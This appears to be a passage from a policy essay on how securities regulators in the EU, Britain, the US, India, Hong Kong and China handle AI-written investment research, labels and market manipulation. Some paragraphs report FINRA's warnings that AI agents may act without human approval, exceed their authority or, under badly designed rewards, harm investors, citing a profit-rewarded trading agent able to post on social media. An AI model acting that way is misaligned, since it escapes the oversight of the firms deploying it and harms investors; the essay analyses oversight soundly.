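In 2016 hoaxers sent out a fake press release about accounting problems at the construction company Vinci. Bloomberg published the claims, and Vinci's shares briefly fell by about 18%. The French markets regulator fined Bloomberg €5 million in 2019 because it should have known the claims were false, and an appeal court later reduced the fine to €3 million. In the US, Bloomberg had won the Emulex case over a similar hoax because carelessness wasn't enough for liability under Rule 10b-5. The comparison isn't exact, since investors brought the American case and a regulator brought the French one.

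The EU regulation also requires people who produce investment recommendations to take reasonable care to present information objectively and to disclose their interests. More detailed rules require them to separate facts from opinions and to make clear any doubts about a source's reliability. These duties would cover some framing bias. They also apply to independent analysts and some others who regularly propose trades, so a European newsletter can have duties that an American one would not have under *Lowe*.

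The lower standard doesn't guarantee compensation, because the regulation mainly provides for penalties and investors who want damages have to rely on national law. In Britain, criminal liability for misleading statements still requires knowledge, recklessness or dishonest concealment.

This standard also makes it easier to deal with an agent that posts on its own. A regulator can examine what the broker should have known and checked about the agent, even when nobody intended to mislead. The regulator would still have to show that it was the broker who spread the information and that the broker should have known it was false, which could be difficult if the agent had a long record of accurate posts.

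### Labels on AI-written text

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required organizations to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

A website that automatically posts stock reports with no human review might have to label them, although a report on a single company may not always be a matter of public interest. A broker's note that goes only to clients may not count as informing the public. Even if the broker published its note on the toolmaker publicly, it could probably rely on the exception, because an analyst reviewed the note and the broker took responsibility for it. Readers would then see no label, even though the analyst missed the invented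 backlog.

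## How regulators have responded

The EU wrote a labelling duty specifically for AI. Securities regulators in the US and Britain have mostly kept their existing rules and told firms how to apply them to AI. Regulators in India and Hong Kong, and China's association of brokers, have gone further and made specific demands about investment research.

### Supervising brokers

FINRA reminded US brokers in June 2024 that its rules apply to language models as they do to any other tool. It gives more detailed guidance in its annual oversight reports. The 2026 report, published on 9 December 2025, was the first with a separate section on generative AI. The law firm Debevoise compared it with the previous edition in *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) and found that the earlier edition mentioned three uses of generative AI, while the 2026 edition added a dozen, including drafting documents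 and judging the tone of a text.

FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms approve each tool formally before using it, with both business and technical experts involved. It also suggests several kinds of testing, logging and review. Applied to the broker that published the toolmaker's invented $310 million backlog, they might have helped in these ways:

| What FINRA suggests | What it might have revealed |
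|---|---|
| Test the tool for accuracy and reliability | The tool often invents figures |
| Store prompts and outputs | The backlog came from the model, not the analyst |
| Record which model version the firm used and when | The errors began after an update |
| Have people review outputs, with regular checks for errors and bias | The company publishes no backlog |

FINRA states in the introduction that the report creates no new requirements and no new interpretations of existing ones, so a broker that keeps no prompt logs hasn't broken a rule merely by ignoring the report. But FINRA's supervision rule is binding, and it requires a "reasonably designed supervisory system". A broker that let a model draft research and never tested the model would have trouble meeting that standard, especially after FINRA had described the risk. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, concludes that FINRA expects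 at least some human oversight or adapted quality testing. Law firms that sell compliance advice have some reason to read guidance strictly, but a FINRA examiner might well read it the same way.

Logs also create a legal risk for the broker. If they show that a tool invented figures in ten earlier notes and nobody acted, they are good evidence of recklessness. A cautious broker might therefore prefer not to collect them, which is a weakness of leaving the choice to firms.

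The 2026 report was also the first to discuss AI agents. FINRA warned that an agent may act without human approval or exceed its authority, and that a badly designed reward could lead it to harm investors or markets. Byrd's simulated trading program, which was rewarded for profit and could post on social media, is an example of such a design. In January 2026 FINRA asked brokers how they were handling agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026).

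The 2027 report followed on 7 December 2026. According to Almazora, it warns of agents compounding hallucinated errors and of limited auditability, which means it may be hard to reconstruct what an agent did. Suppose one agent mistakes the toolmaker's first-quarter revenue for the year-earlier figure. A second calculates growth of 4.6%, a third writes that growth is accelerating, and a fourth raises the target price. The last three steps each follow sensibly from the one before, so a reviewer who checks only the target price may find nothing wrong.

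FINRA suggests that firms give agents narrow access to systems, keep them out of trading, payments and changes to customer accounts, log their activity in detail, and make clear who can shut them down. These safeguards mostly protect customers' money. An agent that can't trade could still post the false backlog on the broker's social media account, unless the broker also restricts publishing. The safeguards are again voluntary, and voluntary guidance may not have changed much so far. Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reported in August that few firms had clear policies on human oversight of AI.

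European regulators have taken a similar approach. In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, issued a statement on investment firms that use AI to serve retail clients. ESMA said that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. The statement explains existing law and adds no duties. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra rules for AI. It relies on firms' general duty to seek good outcomes for retail customers, and on rules that hold named senior managers accountable for their part of the business.

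### Rules for investment research

Three Asian authorities have addressed AI in research directly:

| | China | India | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Securities Association of China | Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) | Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) |
| Date | October 2026 | December 2024 | November 2024 |
| Main demand | Analysts must not adopt unverified AI output | Analysts must tell clients how far they use AI | A person must check AI output for factual accuracy before clients receive it |
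| Legal force | Instruction in a report to brokers | Binding regulation | Guidance on how to meet binding duties |

The Chinese association sent its report to brokers shortly before 14 October. *中证协报告：禁止分析师直接采信AI生成的未经核验内容* (证券时报, Securities Times, 2026) summarizes the findings. Brokers generally hadn't defined where analysts may use AI in research or set requirements for AI-supplied material. A few analysts had used false AI-generated content in public without checking it. The report covers business in 2025, so these problems predate Founder Securities' housing report with the misdated cabinet meeting.

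The association's wording leaves it unclear how binding the report is. The report "recommends" that brokers set up internal checks on whether AI output is true, logical and compliant, but "prohibits" analysts from directly adopting unverified data, opinions, market projections or conclusions from AI. In a column for the same newspaper, Li Jianfeng (2026) treats the prohibition as a red line and says the association has written AI checks into industry norms for the first time. Li also notes that the association's existing code of practice requires a quality review before publication but has no specific rules on AI.

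The report itself is probably not binding. It is a statistical report on the year's business, the association hasn't amended its code, and the news account mentions no penalty. But the association can discipline brokers for breaking the code, and it will probably regard the prohibited conduct as careless, so brokers have good reason to comply.

Li's best argument is that false AI content is often published because the broker never controlled its sources. Analysts combine public information, interview notes, outside databases and AI material in one draft, and nobody can trace a figure to its origin. If that is right, a final check comes too late to work well, and brokers need to record sources from the start. The association's report also recommends controls on sources, on payments to outside experts and on analysts' social media posts. Li adds that fund managers now pay brokers less in commissions,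 and that this pressure makes it attractive to use AI to produce many poor reports cheaply.

India's rule is plainly binding. In December 2024, SEBI amended its regulations for research analysts. An analyst who uses AI must tell clients the extent of that use and is solely responsible for research based on its output, however small the role of AI. The responsibility may matter more than the disclosure, because an analyst who publishes an invented backlog can't shift responsibility to the vendor, even if the client knew that AI was involved.

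In a circular of 12 November 2024, Hong Kong's SFC classed the use of language models for investment research, advice and recommendations as high risk. For these uses, it expects firms to validate the model, monitor it, and have a person check the facts in its output before passing it on. Firms should also tell users that they are dealing with AI and that it may be wrong. The circular isn't legislation, but the SFC can consider a breach when judging whether a firm is fit to keep its licence.

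The SFC also wants firms to test how much the output changes when the prompt is reworded, which could reveal some framing problems. If a small change in the instructions makes the model describe a toolmaker as shrinking rather than growing, the firm learns that the model's slant is unstable. None of the other regulators' demands comes as close to addressing decision flips.

### The SEC's abandoned proposal

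The SEC came closest to a new rule on 26 July 2023, when it proposed restricting how brokers and advisers use predictive analytics and similar technology, including AI, to interact with investors. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the proposal aimed to stop firms from using such technology to influence investors in ways that benefit the firm at the investors' expense. Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralize the conflicts of interest involved, not just disclose them.

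The SEC withdrew its proposal on conflicts of interest in the use of predictive data analytics on 12 June 2025, along with 13 other proposals. *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (SEC, 2025) says the agency doesn't intend to issue final rules and would have to issue a new proposal to pursue them.

The abandoned proposal might have affected the short AI digests that brokers show to retail customers, which a broker could tune to make ordinary news sound urgent. Existing US rules require brokers to put retail customers' interests first when they recommend something, but a digest that only explains why a stock is moving may not count as a recommendation. The proposed rule would probably have covered it. The rule would have done little about an honest error in a backlog figure, which isn't a conflict of interest, and nothing about an anonymous post.

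Critics objected that the proposal defined technology so broadly that it could have covered a spreadsheet. Their objection had merit, because a broker with a conflict of interest can mislead customers with a spreadsheet too, and a rule against such conflicts doesn't need to mention technology.

### Enforcement and surveillance

The SEC has since put more emphasis on fraud cases. *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* (Law360) reports that its enforcement lawyers are looking for people who use AI to deceive social media users and companies that fail to properly disclose their own use of AI. The enforcement director, David Woodcock, said on 30 October 2026 that AI had made scams much easier and cheaper to produce at scale, and that brokers need processes to protect retail investors. *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) reports these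 remarks at the end of an interview mainly about what AI companies tell their shareholders. That focus may fairly reflect the SEC's priorities, because investors have far more money in AI companies than they are likely to lose to AI-written posts.

A week earlier, the SEC (2026) had published its examination priorities for the fiscal year that began in October. They include "super intelligence and other advanced technologies" that may affect fraud prevention and investor protection. Almazora (2026) points out in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* that the previous year's list referred to artificial intelligence. The priorities show more than 34,000 regulated firms and other bodies what examiners will look at, but they aren't rules, and the new term doesn't create a new duty.

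The priorities also cover omnibus accounts, which foreign financial institutions often use to trade in the US. These accounts pool many customers' trades, so the American broker may not know who is behind an order. An investigator who finds a false post and a suspicious trade may then be unable to connect them to the same person. The SEC plans to coordinate its reviews of these accounts with a task force that pursues cross-border pump-and-dump schemes, in which the organizers promote a stock and then sell it to the people they persuaded.

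In July 2026 the SEC set up a working group on fraud against retail investors, including pump-and-dump schemes and market manipulation, according to Deloitte's *SEC Establishes Retail Fraud Working Group* (2026). The SEC is also adopting AI. Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI* (2026) describes a task force, created in August 2025, that develops tools to help staff with decisions such as where to focus examinations.

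It is too early to tell whether this attention will lead to cases about AI-written investor narratives. In November the SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions for the fiscal year that ended in September, fewer than the year before. Of these, 113 were follow-on proceedings to bar or suspend people after an earlier conviction or order. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) warns clients not to relax, because the agency's leaders say they don't judge success by the number of cases and want staff to do more. The SEC's totals don't show how many cases involved AI-written text.

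The SEC's 13 trading suspensions that year may be a better guide to how it could respond to a flood of false posts. All 13 concerned suspected manipulation of companies based in Asia. The SEC can suspend trading without identifying who wrote a post or proving what that person knew, so it can act while a scheme is still running. But a suspension also prevents honest shareholders from selling, and someone who wanted to hurt a company might welcome it.

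Brokers can also warn one another through a centre that FINRA opened in March 2026 for sharing intelligence on fraud and cyberattacks. By November, more than 1,300 firms had joined, about 41% of the roughly 3,184 it oversees. But persuasive text is only one of the threats they face. FINRA's 2027 report describes criminals who take over customers' accounts and use them to push up the price of small stocks, which requires no investor narrative. Its report a year earlier described a continued rise in text message and social media scams that draw victims into buying small stocks.

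The EU and Britain have a more formal system for spotting manipulation. Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation and Britain's version of it, trading venues and firms that arrange or execute trades must monitor them and report suspicious ones to the regulator. The duty is the same whether a person or a model wrote the rumour. This system works well against someone like Sun, who traded the product he was writing about. It works poorly against people like Ban, who apparently made no trade, because trade surveillance starts with an order. Detecting the manipulation also requires someone to notice the text.

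In February 2024, ESMA warned people who post investment recommendations on social media that the market abuse rules apply to them. In March 2025, it advised retail investors not to rely solely on AI tools, which can give inaccurate or outdated information. Neither warning changed the law. They may help well-meaning users who don't know the rules, but a deliberate manipulator will ignore them.

### International bodies

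The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities for the G20 countries, warned in November 2024 that generative AI could increase fraud and disinformation in financial markets. It asked authorities to improve their monitoring and to consider whether existing rules were adequate. In October 2025 it reported that most of this monitoring was still at an early stage, partly because authorities lacked agreed definitions and comparable data.

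The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) published a consultation report on AI in March 2025. The risks that respondents to its surveys raised most often included malicious use, faulty models and data, dependence on a few suppliers, and problems in how people work with AI. IOSCO found that some regulators were applying existing rules while others were developing new ones, and it didn't recommend either course.

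Neither body can impose rules on a broker or fine a forum user. Their most useful contribution would probably be shared statistics. FINRA counts firms that report using generative AI, the Chinese association surveys research departments, and the SEC counts enforcement actions of every kind. A regulator couldn't tell from any of these figures whether false AI-written narratives became more common last year.

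### The limits of review and labels

FINRA, the SFC and the Chinese association all rely heavily on people to check what a model writes. This could work well when there is little to check. The memos that Claude wrote in the study by Luo and colleagues averaged about 50 claims. If each claim takes two minutes to check, a note with 50 claims takes 100 minutes, and an analyst who publishes two notes a week spends 3 hours and 20 minutes on checking. If AI allows the analyst to publish ten a week, checking takes almost 17 hours.

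The analyst could instead check only the ten claims in each note that matter most to the recommendation. Checking ten notes would then take the original 3 hours and 20 minutes, but 400 claims a week would go unchecked. At the error rate in those memos, about five of those claims would be wrong. Most of these errors would be minor if the analyst chose well, but the analyst would still miss an omission like that of the toolmaker's 2% fall.

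Tedium makes errors harder to catch. At the same error rate, a reviewer finds one mistake in about 78 claims, and it is difficult to stay alert through the rest. Xue and colleagues' results suggest that the most overloaded analysts would also be the ones affected. If a regulator requires human review without considering workload, reviewers may sign off with little checking. A better test would be to plant a few errors in drafts and measure how many the reviewers catch, which FINRA's advice on testing would allow but doesn't specify.

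Labeling research as AI-assisted does not correct any wrong figures in it. Most analysts in the survey by Christ and colleagues already used AI, so a label for any use of it could end up on most research, and readers would learn little from it. The same label would apply whether an analyst had a model tidy one paragraph or let it choose the rating. India's requirement to disclose the extent of AI use is better for this reason, although an analyst can satisfy it with a vague sentence in the client's terms and conditions.

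Labels help establish responsibility. Bloomberg's faulty summaries are among the best-documented AI errors because Bloomberg had labelled them as AI-generated, whereas nobody outside Founder Securities can tell whether AI misdated the cabinet meeting. A label on each document could also help researchers measure error rates without relying on AI detectors.

Rules for firms don't reach pseudonymous forum users, and a manipulator won't label AI-written posts honestly. Websites can act faster than regulators, as Seeking Alpha did when it prohibited AI-written articles, but the owners of a site that earns money from page views may not want to. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take steps against certain criminal offences, including making misleading statements about investments. Its duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025. Moderators still have to judge whether a post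 is false and whether its author knew that, usually with less evidence than a court would have.

### Old rules or new ones

The main argument for technology-neutral rules is that an investor who loses money on a false backlog figure suffers the same loss whoever wrote it. A rule that applies only to AI-written text would also require proof that AI wrote it, and detectors are weakest on text that people have edited. A manipulator could therefore escape the rule by rewriting a few sentences. Detectors might also mistake an honest author's dull prose for AI text, leaving the author to prove otherwise. Existing rules also leave room for the benefits of AI, such as the wider coverage of small companies that Bradshaw and colleagues found on Seeking Alpha. Finally, regulators write rules slowly, and a detailed standard based on the models of 2024 would already look dated.

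Supporters of new rules can reply that the existing ones assume someone wrote the text and can explain it. That assumption is false when an AI agent posts without approval, and doubtful when an analyst signs a view that a model formed. Guidance also works best on firms that already wanted to behave well. In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who is accountable when it causes harm. The committee was mostly asking for existing rules to be clarified, which suggests that firms' uncertainty about the law is itself a problem.

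A few narrow duties on firms seem easier to justify than a separate AI rulebook. Regulators could require any firm that publishes research to keep the model's output alongside the final version and to name a person who approved publication. These duties wouldn't depend on software that detects AI text, because a firm knows which tools it provides, though they might miss an analyst who secretly uses a chatbot. They would also remove the advantage a broker now gets from keeping no logs. Small firms would pay proportionally more, but storing text is cheap compared with reviewing it.

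The US is unlikely to adopt such duties soon. The SEC has dropped its main proposal, and FINRA began a review in 2025 that aims partly to remove unnecessary burdens from its rules. A new prohibition would add little against anonymous manipulators, because spreading false information to move a price is already illegal in all of these markets. Regulators need to identify them, which depends more on staff, trading data, and cooperation from platforms and foreign authorities.
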